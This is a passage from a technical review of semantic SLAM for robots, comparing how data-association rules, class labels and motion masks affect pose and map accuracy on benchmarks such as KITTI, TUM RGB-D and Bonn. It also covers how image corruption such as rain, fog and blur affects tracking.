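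$$\hat{D} = \arg\max_{D}\; p(D \mid \mathcal{X}^0, \mathcal{L}^0, \mathcal{Z}), \qquad \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{\mathcal{L}} = \arg\max_{\mathcal{X},\mathcal{L}}\; \log p(\mathcal{Z} \mid \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{L}, \hat{D}).$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ stands for all the measurements. This rule moved the robot in the corridor to 10.96 m.

Bowman and colleagues replaced it with *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. The first gives every pairing of a detection and a landmark a weight, by adding up the probabilities of all sets of matches that contain the pairing. The second solves for poses and landmarks with all the pairings in the cost at once, alongside the usual odometry terms:

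$$w_{kj} = \sum_{D:\,k \to j} p(D \mid \mathcal{X}^i, \mathcal{L}^i, \mathcal{Z}), \qquad \mathcal{X}^{i+1}, \mathcal{L}^{i+1} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{X},\mathcal{L}} \sum_k \sum_j w_{kj}\, e_{kj}^2 .$$

The new poses give new weights, and the cycle repeats. The number of terms in the sum over $D$ grows very fast with the number of objects in view. A later paper, *Probabilistic Data Association for Semantic SLAM at Scale*, shortens the sum by including only the $k$ best assignments. Bowman and colleagues saved time by computing the weights once for each keyframe (an image the system keeps for the map), so a weight distorted by a wrong label stayed distorted.

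If the corridor robot uses the weights from the earlier table, 43% for the door and 57% for the window, the average puts it at 10.55 m, which fits neither landmark. A second cycle that treats 10.55 m as exact then weights the window over the door by about 900 to 1, and the estimate still ends up at 10.96 m. Bowman's first weights would have avoided this because they treat the odometry position as exact, which puts the window ten standard deviations away and leaves the label with no influence. But this assumption also makes correct labels nearly useless. With landmarks 1 m apart, a label changes the match only if the odometry error is between 48 and 52 cm.

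Doherty and colleagues kept the candidates separate instead of averaging them. Their *max-mixture factor* scores a pose by whichever candidate explains the detection best:

$$f(x, \ell) = \max_{j \,\in\, \mathcal{H} \cup \{\varnothing\}} \; p(z \mid x, \ell_j)\; p(d = j \mid \mathcal{Z}^-).$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate landmarks, and $w_j = p(d=j \mid \mathcal{Z}^-)$ is the weight of candidate $j$, fixed when the detection arrives. If all candidates have the same measurement noise, the factor adds the smallest value of $e_j^2 - 2\ln w_j$ to the sum of squares. The candidate with the smallest value can change as the pose estimate changes, so the detection can still be matched to a different landmark.

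The symbol $\varnothing$ is the *null hypothesis*, that the detection matches nothing on the map. Doherty and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 and a very broad Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about $10^5$. In the corridor, the penalty for discarding a detection is about 32, on a scale where an error of one standard deviation has a penalty of 1. A false match to a place 100 m away would have a penalty of tens of thousands, so the solver discards the detection, which then no longer affects the estimate. The window's penalty is only 4.1, less than the penalty for discarding, so the null hypothesis does not protect against a false match to a neighbouring object.

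Zhang, Hong and Leonard (2026), in *Semantic Semi-Incremental Data-Association-Free Object SLAM*, take no matches from the front end at all. Their method treats matching as a clustering problem over the whole run:

$$\min_{x,\,y,\,y_s}\; f_{\text{odom}}(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \min_{j \le K} \Big\{ \lVert R_{i_k}^{\top}(y_j - t_{i_k}) - \bar z_k \rVert^2_{\Sigma} + w_s^2\, \lVert y_{s,j} - \bar z_{s,k} \rVert^2_{\Sigma_s} \Big\}.$$

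The first term in the braces compares the measured position $\bar z_k$ of an object with the position $y_j$ of landmark $j$, as seen from a pose with rotation $R_{i_k}$ and position $t_{i_k}$. The second compares the detection's semantic vector $\bar z_{s,k}$ with the landmark's vector $y_{s,j}$. For a detector with fixed classes, the detection's vector has a 1 for the reported class and 0 everywhere else.

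The solver first uses the current path to place all the detections in one coordinate frame and appends the weighted semantic vector to each. The standard k-means algorithm then groups them into $K$ clusters, each of which becomes a landmark. With the groups fixed, an ordinary SLAM solver re-estimates the path, and the two steps repeat. $K$ is not known in advance, so an outer loop chooses it by minimising the position and odometry cost plus a penalty $\beta K$. An extra landmark therefore has to lower the position and odometry cost by more than $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues left the semantic term out of this outer loop, so wrong labels alone cannot justify an extra landmark.

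The semantic weight determines how large a displacement counts as much as a wrong class. In Zhang and colleagues' settings, that displacement is 14 cm in the simulated grids and 71 cm in the kitchen trials. With the kitchen setting, the robot would match a door mislabelled as a window to the window at 13 m once the odometry was off by more than 25 cm in that direction.

### The door, seen again

Suppose the robot stands still and detects the door again at 2 m, this time with the label "door". The correct label doesn't help the single-match system, because its gate now admits only the window, and its estimate moves on to 10.98 m.

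The mixture still has both the door and the window as candidates for each detection. Doherty and colleagues computed the weights from label and geometry together, but the calculation here uses only the label probabilities, so that the geometry counts once. These probabilities multiply to 0.1 × 0.9 if both detections show the door and 0.9 × 0.1 if both show the window, so the labels favour neither. The geometry favours the door by about 7 to 1. After the first detection the window was slightly ahead, with an objective value of 4.1 against 4.6 (lower is better). Now the door has 4.8 and the window 8.7, so the best solution switches back to 10.00 m.

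A solver may still fail to find the solution at 10.00 m. The peak between the two solutions has grown from 28 to 52, because a position halfway between them now fits two detections badly instead of one. A solver that has settled at 10.96 m therefore needs other evidence to move it. Suppose the robot reads a wall tag whose printed number identifies it beyond doubt, and each reading fixes the robot's position to within 10 cm. One reading moves the estimate to 10.66 m, and both detections stay matched to the window. Two readings move it to 10.50 m, where the correctly labelled detection switches to the door. That switch brings the estimate to 10.25 m, where the mislabelled detection switches as well, and the estimate returns to 10.00 m.

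Doherty and colleagues suggest that the null hypothesis also helps here by lowering the penalty between two matches. Whether it does depends on the landmark spacing. When landmarks are 1 m apart, the null hypothesis caps the penalty at 32 per detection, which is just above the peak, so it changes nothing. When they are 2 m apart, the cap cuts the penalty at the midpoint by two thirds, from about 100 per detection to 32.

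### The 2019 tests: numbered tags and parked cars

To test these rules under label errors, Doherty and colleagues needed a real run with known matches. They drove a small robot car indoors for about 25 minutes and 1.08 km and recorded 702 sightings of 262 printed tags. Each tag carried a machine-readable number, which gave the correct match for every sighting. Instead of this number, the estimators received one of two artificial classes, depending on whether the number was odd or even. Doherty and colleagues chose two classes because this was among the hardest settings they found, since a label then rules out only about half of the tags.

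The experiments flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels at random and, separately, added up to ten times a baseline amount of odometry noise. Errors rose with both kinds of noise under every matching rule. Expectation-maximisation and the mixtures generally did better than single matching, and the mixture with a null hypothesis had the lowest error at every mislabelling rate. In a run with 10% of labels wrong and some extra odometry noise, single matching produced a map with hallways that did not exist.

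At a 50% error rate, a two-class label carries no information, so an estimator that knows the error rate has to rely on geometry alone. The mixture with a null hypothesis still performed best at this rate, which suggests that much of its advantage has little to do with labels. The robot also saw each tag fewer than three times on average during the run, so later detections had little chance to correct an early mistake.

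The test on sequence 05 of the KITTI driving data, described earlier, supports the same interpretation, because every landmark was a car and labels could not help tell them apart.

| Matching rule | Root-mean-square position error | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|
| One most likely match | 62.35 m | 126.46 m |
| Expectation-maximisation | 12.11 m | 30.76 m |
| Max-mixture | 11.37 m | 23.23 m |
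| Max-mixture with null hypothesis | 7.70 m | 19.88 m |

Most of the improvement came from no longer committing to one match. Replacing the average with a maximum gained only 0.7 m, and adding the option to reject every candidate gained another 3.7 m. Even with these changes, cars were not especially good landmarks. On the same sequence, Bowman and colleagues had used cars to cut a stereo odometry system's drift from 4.08% to 1.31% of the distance travelled, but a stereo SLAM system that used only feature points reached 0.63%.

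### New comparisons in 2026

The ranking of these rules depended on the scene in the *BPDA-GMM* study, where Canh and colleagues ran older and newer rules with the same odometry, measurement model and back end in five simulated scenes with random class confusion. In an outdoor loop with only nine landmarks, expectation-maximisation had an absolute trajectory error of 31 m, compared with 44 and 54 m for two methods that track several sets of matches explicitly. In a city scene, expectation-maximisation did worse than those two methods, with an error of 8.0 m compared with 3.9 and 3.4 m. In a third scene, made of repeated urban structures, the errors of all the rules were within about 30 cm of one another.

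Canh and colleagues' own method had the lowest error in four of the five scenes. It gives more weight to landmarks that already have many detections and reserves some probability for new ones. When they switched off its label likelihood in the simulated city, the error rose from 3.03 to 4.09 m, and the share of landmarks with the correct class fell from 62 to 25%. A single run may make such figures look more precise than they are. In a separate sensitivity test over 42 random seeds, the same method averaged about 6.3 m at its recommended settings. If that test used the same city, the 3.03 m result was lucky. They also raised the misclassification rate step by step and found that their method's error grew more slowly than that of the other methods.

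Zhang and colleagues ran the more careful sweep, with 20 simulations for each setting. One of their simulated worlds was a flat grid with 500 poses and 100 landmarks, each detected ten times. They compared each estimated path with the path computed from the same measurements when every match is correct. Sensor noise affects both paths, so the difference between them isolates the error caused by wrong matches.

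The versions that used labels generally had lower trajectory errors than those that used only positions, but the advantage shrank as the mislabelling rate rose. The same happened when continuous feature vectors with added Gaussian noise replaced the class labels. After clustering, the share of landmarks with the wrong class was far below the raw mislabelling rate.

Zhang and colleagues plot the median of each set of 20 runs and a band that covers the middle half. These plots show typical performance but hide rare failures. Four of the 20 runs could fail outright without appearing in the band, and false loop closures usually cause this kind of failure.

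### Kitchens and a swimming pool

To test with real detections, Zhang and colleagues steered a humanoid robot through a kitchen several times and used Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network, to find 21 objects. Each cluster contained objects of different classes in one layout and of a single class in the other. Tags next to the objects provided a reference path.

| | Different classes together | Same class together |
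|---|---|---|
| Odometry alone | 26.4 cm | 20.0 cm |
| Object SLAM with single matches | 36.1 cm | 14.7 cm |
| Clustering by position only | 3.4 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Clustering by position and label | 3.3 cm | 3.7 cm |

The labels made the estimated path a millimetre or two more accurate. Almost all of the gain over odometry came from clustering positions over the whole run. Labels improved the map more, by helping to recover landmarks that position-only clustering had missed and to remove extra ones. Part of that improvement may come from another change, which was to process the run in short segments before joining them.

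The system with single matches did worse than odometry alone in the first layout, so its landmarks did more harm than good. The comparison is imperfect because this system used a different detector, and Zhang and colleagues found the system very sensitive to hand-set thresholds.

In the layout with same-class clusters, the clustering method merged neighbouring objects into one landmark, yet every landmark on the finished map had the correct class. Accurate labels are therefore weak evidence that the matches were right. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Object Association and Pose Updating for Semantic SLAM*, had the same problem in hospital scenes, where two similar objects side by side could swap identities between frames. They tracked each object through a group of neighbouring keyframes, usually fewer than ten, before matching it to the map, because motion over such a short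 time distinguishes objects that have the same label.

The last trial was underwater and had no list of classes. A remotely operated vehicle used a camera and a sonar to record lobster cages, seaweed, tyres and other objects in an indoor pool. Each detection carried a feature vector from DINO, a foundation model for images. Clustering by position alone merged a cage with nearby seaweed, but adding the feature vectors kept them apart. Zhang and colleagues judge the vectors critical here because sonar depths and accumulated drift had made the positions too noisy.

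This fits the corridor calculation, in which labels matter most when position is least certain. But the pool had no reference path, so this judgement is based on looking at the maps. Both versions also assigned some bad measurements of small objects, such as a hand net and pipes, to nearby landmarks. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the penalty $\beta$ for adding a landmark is too high for a few stray detections to create a new one.

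### What a vote can repair

Zhang and colleagues' method gives each landmark the class assigned to most of its detections. Suppose each of ten detections has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and only two classes exist. The wrong class wins or ties the vote for about 1 landmark in 600. With 100 landmarks and ten detections each, about 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but most likely every landmark still gets the correct class.

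If the same 100 errors all fall on ten objects that the detector always misclassifies, such as doors with large glass panes, the mislabelling rate is still 10%, but all ten landmarks get the wrong class, and more views do not help. Zhang and colleagues state that voting corrects a label if the detector classifies the object correctly in most frames and the position information matches those frames to the right landmark.

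The second half of that condition can fail even when label errors are rare. When the single-match system assigned a door mislabelled as a window to the actual window, it also recorded the "window" vote there. The window's record then looks unanimous and the door's contains no wrong vote, so the map shows no sign of the error.

Some systems compare only objects of the same class, so they never reach a vote. *Semantic SLAM with Autonomous Object-Level Data Association* (Qian, Patath and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system and reports that its detector sometimes gave one object different labels, which led to wrong matches. The appearance check could not correct this because it described each object with a vocabulary of visual features specific to its class. A chair labelled as a table was described in table terms and compared only with tables. For future work, the paper proposes scoring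 how similar two classes are instead of excluding every mismatch.

Fixing an object's class at the first sighting is also risky. On a drone flight past 84 indoor objects, Canh and colleagues compared the *SlideSLAM* rule, which does this, with their own rule, which keeps a running vote. The *SlideSLAM* rule mapped none of the five refrigerators and four plants. The voting rule found most of both, but also placed some refrigerators where there were none.

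### Labels without a fixed list

Open-vocabulary systems have no fixed list of labels to vote on, so *MCOO-SLAM* (2025) clusters image features instead. It encodes each image segment three times with CLIP: once as part of the full image, once with its background and once without. It then clusters the vectors from all views of an object and keeps the one nearest the centre of the largest cluster. Like voting, this discards a few odd views but preserves an error that most views share.

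Systems also differ in how they use the vector in matching. Hong, Choi and Leonard (2024), in *Semantic Enhancement for Object SLAM with Heterogeneous Multimodal Large Language Model Agents*, first apply the chi-squared distance test, then check that the semantic vectors of the detection and the landmark are similar enough. In preliminary tests, this two-stage check was more robust to look-alike objects than a single weighted score. The system needs no confusion matrix, but its vectors encode the name the detector produced rather than the image, so a wrong name produces a wrong vector.

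Their system is distinctive because it rechecks its map. It draws the mapped landmarks as boxes on the current camera image and passes the picture to three language-model agents that can also process images. One agent checks whether each label fits the contents of its box. Another writes a more specific label, such as one that distinguishes two shoes by colour, and the third merges duplicates. If an agent finds a landmark to be wrong, the system removes its factors from the graph, so they no longer affect the pose estimate. None of the four matching rules can use a later image to remove a wrong landmark's factors.

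Hong and colleagues tested the system on scenes with 11 to 32 objects and report more accurate labels and fewer false landmarks than the systems they compared it with. The check depends on the estimated pose, which it also helps to protect. If that estimate is off, a box can land beside its object, and the agent may then reject a correct landmark.

*Compact Object-Level Representations with Open-Vocabulary Understanding for Indoor Visual Relocalization* (2026) describes a system that finds a camera's position in an existing map by matching objects to landmarks in two ways. A CLIP vector of the object's image gives one set of candidate landmarks, and a CLIP encoding of a language model's description of the object gives another. If both point to the same landmark, the system accepts the match, then compares the neighbouring objects to filter out errors. This agreement is useful evidence, but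 weaker than agreement between independent sources, because both descriptions come from the same picture and a reflection or half-hidden object can make both wrong.

In *VLG-Loc* (2025), landmark names affect the pose estimate more directly. A vision-language model lists the landmarks it finds in each camera image, including specific ones such as a snack shelf or a shop's name. For every candidate pose, the system works out which landmarks on a labelled floor map should be visible and scores the pose by how well their names match the model's list. A wrong name therefore lowers the score of the true pose and raises the score of any pose from which a landmark with that name should be visible.

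A robot that keeps a map for a long time also needs to remove old mistakes from it. *OmniSLAM* (2026) separates two ways of revising an object map, changing the identity of old fragments and assigning new surface measurements, because they fail differently. The method improved object maps in short stretches of driving data. But an incorrect outline of an old object can prevent the system from creating a new object inside it, and the effect of pose and depth errors remains untested.

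Open-vocabulary errors are hard to measure the way Doherty and colleagues measured mislabelling, because an open vocabulary has no fixed set of wrong labels to draw from. The nearest equivalent is the Gaussian noise that Zhang and colleagues added to feature vectors. That noise spreads evenly in all directions, whereas real errors tend to occur because separate objects, such as two grey cabinets, have vectors that are too similar.

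### What random errors leave out

Randomly flipped labels differ from real recognition errors, and most of the differences make the experiment too easy. One is that a flipped detection keeps its accurate position. A real detector often mislabels a chair because a table hides half of it, and then the bounding box is wrong too, so the system gets the wrong landmark and the wrong distance at once.

The experiments may also give the estimator information it would not have in the field. Doherty and colleagues assume a known confusion matrix and draw their label errors from a matrix of the same form. An estimator that is given the true error rate can put less weight on labels as they get worse, and none at 50%. In the corridor, where geometry alone produces 16% false matches, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time still does no harm if the estimator is given that rate. If the estimator is given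 a rate of 10% instead, false matches rise to 23%. With that setting, the robot would do better to ignore its labels once the true error rate exceeds about 27%. A detector that was tuned in daylight and runs in a dim basement could plausibly exceed that rate, and a sweep with a known confusion matrix would not reveal the problem.

Some studies vary the structure of the errors but measure outcomes other than the path. *SEMNAV* (2025) gave a navigating robot segmentation images with 0, 1, 10 and 30% of categories wrong. The robot's success rate fell as the errors increased. In a second test, wrong categories and errors concentrated in one part of the image did more harm than inaccurate object boundaries.

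In *VCS-SLAM*, Jha, Yuan and Fang (2026) corrupted image labels in structured patterns and measured the damage to a dense labelled map. Their system gives a label less weight where the depth predicted from the map is uncertain or disagrees with the depth sensor. Its map deteriorated at little more than half the rate of a comparable system's. Because the weights depend only on depth, a wrong label can still get full weight, as when a glass door on a well-mapped wall is labelled as a window. The system tracks the camera using only colour and depth, so the test provides little evidence about pose error in systems that match landmarks by label.

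A more realistic experiment would keep the overall error rate fixed, for example at 10%, and vary how the errors cluster by object, viewing angle or room. Persistent errors of this kind are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues removed laptops, whose screens produced false depth measurements, from their kitchen data before running the comparison.

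## Benchmarks with moving objects: when the label decides which pixels count

In the experiments described so far, a wrong label led the system to match a detection to the wrong landmark. In scenes with moving objects, a wrong label can do harm earlier, because many systems use labels to decide which pixels enter the estimate. They drop every point on classes their designers expect to move, such as people or cars, and compute the camera's motion from the remaining points.

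Ordinary outlier rejection can't replace this step, because it removes moving points only while they are in the minority (Habibpour, Nemati and colleagues, 2025, *RSV-SLAM*). Suppose a stationary camera tracks 200 points, all equally far away, and 120 of them lie on a box that somebody slides 2 cm to the right between two frames. A check that looks for the motion most points agree on will estimate that the camera moved 2 cm to the left, and will reject the 80 stationary points as outliers.

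### What a wrong mask costs

If the mask misses a moving object, the system attributes part of the object's motion to the camera. With 50 of the 200 points on the box and no other check, a least-squares estimate shifts by a quarter of the box's motion, or 0.5 cm per frame. At 30 frames a second, the estimated position of a stationary camera drifts 15 cm every second.

Masking a static object adds no bias, but it often removes the most informative points. Removing 50 of 200 equally informative static points raises the random error by about 15%, but losing nearby points can raise it more. When a camera moves sideways, a point 10 m away shifts five times as far in the image as a point 50 m away, so it carries 25 times the weight in the estimate of that motion. Masking 40 points on a parked car at 10 m loses as much information as masking 1,000 points on buildings at 50 m. It also leaves a hole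 in the map where the car stands.

Both failures can happen even when the network has recognised everything correctly. The rule still masks a parked car and leaves in a chair that someone is pushing. A more accurate network fixes neither failure, because the error comes from using an object's class to decide whether it is moving.

### DynaSLAM and the parked cars

*DynaSLAM* (Bescos, Fácil and colleagues, 2018) made this pipeline familiar. It adds the segmentation network Mask R-CNN to ORB-SLAM2, a widely used system that tracks hand-designed points, and masks 19 classes, which include giraffes but not chairs. For depth cameras, it also adds a geometric test that projects points from five earlier views into the current image. If the camera measures a surface more than 40 cm nearer than predicted, the system masks it as something that has moved in front.

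They compared the two kinds of mask on TUM RGB-D, a benchmark by Sturm and colleagues that includes sequences of two people sitting at a desk or walking around it. The table gives the absolute trajectory error in centimetres.

| Sequence | No mask | Class mask | Geometric mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, camera shifts along three axes | 45.9 | 1.5 | 31.2 | 1.5 |
| Walking, camera rotates | 66.2 | 4.0 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
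| Sitting, camera shifts along three axes | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The geometric test can detect an object only after it moves, and by then some of the motion has already affected the estimate. The class mask detects a walking person in the first frame. Masking seated people, who gesture but mostly stay put, made the estimate slightly worse, which Bescos and colleagues attribute to the remaining points being farther away.

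The same effect is larger on the KITTI driving data. With a single camera, masking vehicles raised the error from 5.33 to 7.55 m on sequence 00, from 21.28 to 26.29 m on sequence 02 and from 12.34 to 14.74 m on sequence 06. Most of the vehicles in these three sequences are parked. On sequence 04, where all of them are moving, masking lowered the error from 1.62 to 0.97 m. With a stereo camera, which measures depth directly, masking raised the error less, from 1.3 to 1.4 m on sequence 00 and from 5.7 to 6.7 m on sequence 02, and did not change it on sequence 06. Since the masked and unmasked systems differ only in the mask, this is good evidence that the masking rule itself caused the increases.

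Masking can also reduce trajectory error without improving frame-to-frame motion estimates. On sequence 09, the stereo trajectory error fell from 3.2 to 1.6 m, although the relative error rose slightly. Bescos and colleagues report that loop closure works more reliably on a map without cars, which would fit this result.

They suggested a compromise: use a parked car to help track the camera, but leave it out of the map. Habibpour and colleagues built a similar system. It estimates each object's velocity, treats slow objects as temporarily still, and uses their points only for odometry. On the TUM walking sequences, its errors were 5.5 to 10.1 cm, compared with 0.6 to 3.5 cm for DynaSLAM. The system also uses a faster, less accurate segmentation network and a different SLAM back end, so its larger errors aren't evidence against the compromise.

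### Swapping only the mask

Newer studies mostly use the Bonn RGB-D Dynamic dataset, in which people also carry boxes and play with balloons. *CAD-SLAM* (2025) contains one of the few tests on this dataset that change only the mask. Its system renders the current map from the estimated camera position and compares the result with the new image. Where something is nearer to the camera than the map predicts, a segmentation model outlines the whole object and the system masks it, whatever its class. The test replaces these masks with the output of a network that masks only people. Errors are again in centimetres.

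| Bonn sequence | No mask | Person mask | Motion mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 52.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Balloon tracking | 15.2 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Moving box 2 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

The person mask removes about nine tenths of the error in the first sequence and a quarter to a third in the other two, where most of the error comes from things other than people.

The effect of a missing mask also depends on the estimator. ORB-SLAM3, the successor of ORB-SLAM2, has no mask, yet its errors on the last two sequences were 3.1 and 3.5 cm. It tracks sparse points and discards those that disagree with the rest, whereas *CAD-SLAM* aligns whole images, so all the pixels of an unmasked balloon affect the alignment.

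*Dynamic Visual SLAM using a General 3D Prior* (2025) reports a similar interaction with learned depth. The system tracks small image patches, and a network supplies both motion masks and a depth for each pixel. Without the depth, switching the mask on lowered the average error on the Wild-SLAM dataset from 1.23 to 0.98 cm. With the depth, as in the full system, it lowered the error from 3.78 to 0.42 cm. Adding the depth therefore made the system more accurate with a mask but roughly tripled its error without one, probably because patches on moving objects stayed in the optimisation. On Bonn, the mask lowered the error from 4.82 to 2.67 cm without the depth. These tests compare runs with and without a mask, but none used gradually worse masks to measure how the error grows.

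### Where class masks fail

A detector can miss an object even when its class is on the list to be masked. In *GeneA-SLAM2*, Qing, Li and colleagues (2025) show a detector missing people while the camera rotates quickly, and they note that people cut off by the image edge are also easy to miss. They added a mask based on local variation in depth. On the TUM sequence with walking people and a rotating camera, their system's error was 3.0 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for NGD-SLAM, a fast system that masks people. They also changed how the system selects its points, so the improvement may not be due to the mask.

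Moving objects that the network has no label for cause larger errors. On one Wild-SLAM sequence with such objects, the single-camera version of DynaSLAM had an error of 42.1 cm. *Dynamic Visual SLAM using a General 3D Prior* lists the same system's errors on four other sequences, and none exceeds 1.8 cm.

One response is to mask people and have the optimiser give less weight to remaining points that fit badly. Soares, Abati and Semini (2025) do this in *VAR-SLAM* with a person detector and a robust cost that adapts its shape to the current residuals, replacing ORB-SLAM3's fixed one. They tested each part alone and both together on two Bonn sequences in which a person puts down a box.

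| | Placing box | Placing box 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.7 cm | 16.1 cm |
| Adaptive weighting only | 65.5 cm | 22.7 cm |
| Person filter only | 6.9 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Both | 2.6 cm | 2.3 cm |

Adaptive weighting alone barely helped, and it increased the error on the second sequence. Once the filter had removed the person, adaptive weighting cut the remaining error by half or more. This is expected from the majority argument, because the optimiser can discount a box but not a person and a box that together fill much of the image. When a large box covered most of the view, the full system still had errors of 25.6 and 23.4 cm. In a static office, where there was nothing to discount, weighting without the person filter raised the error from 7.5 to 9.1 cm.

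In *CAOS-SLAM*, Borghi, Soares and colleagues (2026) try to find the unknown objects explicitly. A panoptic segmentation network, which assigns pixels to objects or to background such as walls, runs whenever the camera has moved far enough. The system groups unassigned regions by depth into candidate objects, then tracks each with a Kalman filter. It masks an object only if the object has moved more than 10 cm from where it started or its speed exceeds a threshold, which rises from 0.15 m/s nearby to 0.40 m/s far away. Parked cars and empty chairs can therefore stay in the estimate.

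The largest gain came on a sequence where a big box repeatedly blocks the camera. The error was 2.7 cm, compared with 49.0 cm for NGD-SLAM and 23.0 cm for Panoptic-SLAM, an older system that also handles unknown objects. Removing the box's points can't restore the hidden background, but it keeps false points out of the map, so the system can find its position again once the box is gone. On three similar sequences, the errors were still 17 to 25 cm.

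With walking robots, which the network had never learned to recognise, the error was 4.0 cm, compared with 9.8 cm for the class-based NGD-SLAM. Borghi and colleagues credit their handling of unknown objects, but their ablation makes this doubtful. A variant that ran the panoptic network on every frame, instead of carrying masks from frame to frame, had an error of 9.9 cm, no better than NGD-SLAM.

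Their trials with a camera on a Spot robot are mixed too. When Spot followed another robot, the error was 67.8 cm with NGD-SLAM and 17.5 cm with their method. This is a hard case for any estimator, because a robot walking ahead at the same speed stays in the same part of the image, so its points are all consistent with a camera that is standing still. But when two robots moved in front of Spot, NGD-SLAM had the lower error, 2.2 cm against 5.0 cm, although neither robot belongs to a class it masks. In crowds of people, NGD-SLAM was sometimes slightly better, as expected, because it masks people.

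Small differences in these tables are unreliable, because even studies that share authors can report very different errors for the same system on the same sequence. For NGD-SLAM on the "placing box" sequence, Soares and colleagues list an error of 1.9 cm, while Borghi and colleagues list a median of 34.8 cm over five runs. For ORB-SLAM3 on the third crowd sequence, they list 62 and 21 cm, respectively. Comparisons within one study, where the researchers switch a single part on and off, are safer than a ranking of systems.

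### Where motion masks fail

Motion masks need no list of classes, but they depend on the camera motion that the system is trying to estimate. The system has to subtract the effect of that motion to tell which pixels moved on their own. If the pose estimate is wrong, the whole background appears to move.

Du and Zhou (2026), in *FLoTS-SLAM*, address this directly. For each pixel they compute $r = \lVert p^* - p \rVert$, where $p^*$ is the place at which a network finds the pixel in the second image and $p$ is the place where the estimated camera motion and depth would put it. A large $r$ suggests independent motion and raises the pixel's uncertainty, but only to the extent that the current alignment is good:

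$$\psi(r) = \beta r^2 + (1-\beta)\log(1+r^2), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\tau - \bar r).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the median of $r$ over all pixels in the current window, and $\tau$ sets the median level at which the behaviour changes. While the median is high, $\beta$ is near zero and the logarithm keeps large residuals from marking the background as moving. As the poses improve, $\psi$ approaches $r^2$ and real motion becomes easier to detect. The median is a good guide only if much of the image is static. Du and Zhou's Bonn tests leave out the sequences with the large obstructing box, where that is least likely to be true.

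Du and Zhou's masks are clearly better than those of DROID-W, an earlier system that looks for image features that disagree between views. On the DAVIS video collection, their average overlap with the true moving regions was 0.73, compared with 0.54 for DROID-W. But when Du and Zhou replaced just the uncertainty estimates in their system with DROID-W's, the average error on Bonn rose only from 2.06 to 2.16 cm. Leaving uncertainty out of the optimisation raised the error to 3.62 cm, so DROID-W's estimates provided about 94% of the benefit of including uncertainty.

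This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating the effect of mask quality on pose. The effect is small, partly because the system first estimates poses from only the pixels it rates most likely to be static. A mask can therefore be wrong in many places without harming the pose estimates, as long as those pixels really are static. A system that uses every unmasked pixel might be more sensitive to mask errors. The mask overlap scores and the trajectory errors also come from different datasets.

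Kim, Seo and Ahn (2026), in *All-St3R SLAM*, mask individual pixels instead of whole objects, so that the still torso of a person waving their arms can help track the camera. They compare the pixel motion expected from the camera's movement with the motion measured by a point-tracking network. In a crowd sequence, the system kept tracking with pixel masks, but masking whole people left so few points that it lost its position three times within 20 keyframes.

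Their ablation is less informative about masks, because the point tracker it removes supplies point matches as well as masks. Without the tracker, the average error rose from 2.46 to 3.64 cm on Bonn and from 2.27 to 2.57 cm on TUM. The effect varied widely between sequences. The tracker cut the error from 8.3 to 2.7 cm on the first crowd sequence, but raised it from 0.7 to 3.0 cm on a TUM sequence of a person at a desk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mask discards useful points in mostly static scenes.

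They also describe two ways the system can miss all or part of a moving object. If an object moves slowly and the system starts a new keyframe before masking all of it, the unmasked part stays in the map until a loop closure near that viewpoint. The network that reconstructs the scene also sometimes flattens a moving object onto the wall behind it, which leaves too little difference in motion to detect.

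### Ghosts and holes in the map

A mask that barely changes the trajectory can still spoil the map. Qing and colleagues argue that too small a mask does far more harm to a dense map than too large a one, because even one missed frame can leave part of a person in the map as an obstacle in a corridor. They therefore remove everything within the depth range of the moving pixels and accept the loss of some background.

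That loss can be large. *CAD-SLAM* compares its maps with those of DG-SLAM, which combines class masks with a geometric check and also masks people and objects that are standing still. The average distance from the true surface to the nearest mapped point was 7.6 cm for *CAD-SLAM* and 15.5 cm for DG-SLAM, which suggests that DG-SLAM's maps have larger gaps. But the two systems differ in much besides their masks, and the share of the surface mapped to within 5 cm was similar, at 47% for *CAD-SLAM* and 44% for DG-SLAM.

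Du and Zhou ran a cleaner test by passing masks from different systems through the same object tracker and reconstruction method. With DROID-W's masks, the tracker followed stationary tables and monitors but lost track of people who were walking. The reconstruction assigned walls and desks to the moving layer, which left gaps in the static layer. A robot that plans its route on the static layer would have no record of those desks. The evidence is example images without error figures, and the test doesn't cover the camera's pose.

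## Benchmarks with bad weather, blur and damaged cameras

Rain, fog, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens affect most or all of the image, so a mask cannot remove them. They weaken the matches used for tracking, mapping and loop closure all at once. Researchers usually study them by degrading a clean recording in software, which changes the images but not the true camera path.

### Lost tracking and silent drift

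In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) made 115 damaged versions of one drive, sequence 00 of KITTI, by applying 23 effects at five levels of severity. Thirteen of the effects, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, change the pixels without regard to the scene. Seven, such as fog, rain and low light, use the distance to each surface or a physical model. The other three combine effects, for example rain with a change of contrast.

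Three single-camera systems ran on these images without retraining. ORB-SLAM2 matches hand-designed point features and closes loops by recognising places it has already visited. DPVO uses a network to track small, randomly placed image patches and has no loop closure. DROID-SLAM uses a network to match images densely and refines all its keyframes together.

| Type of damage | ORB-SLAM2 returned a path | DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path |
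|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 37 of 63 attempts | every recorded attempt |
| Distance-aware | 15 of 23 attempts | every recorded attempt |
| Combined | 10 of 15 attempts | every recorded attempt |

ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path at any recorded severity of Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. The learned systems always returned a path, but their absolute trajectory error was often above 100 m under distance-aware and combined damage. The counts may overstate how often ORB-SLAM2 succeeded, because a path that stops early still counts as returned.

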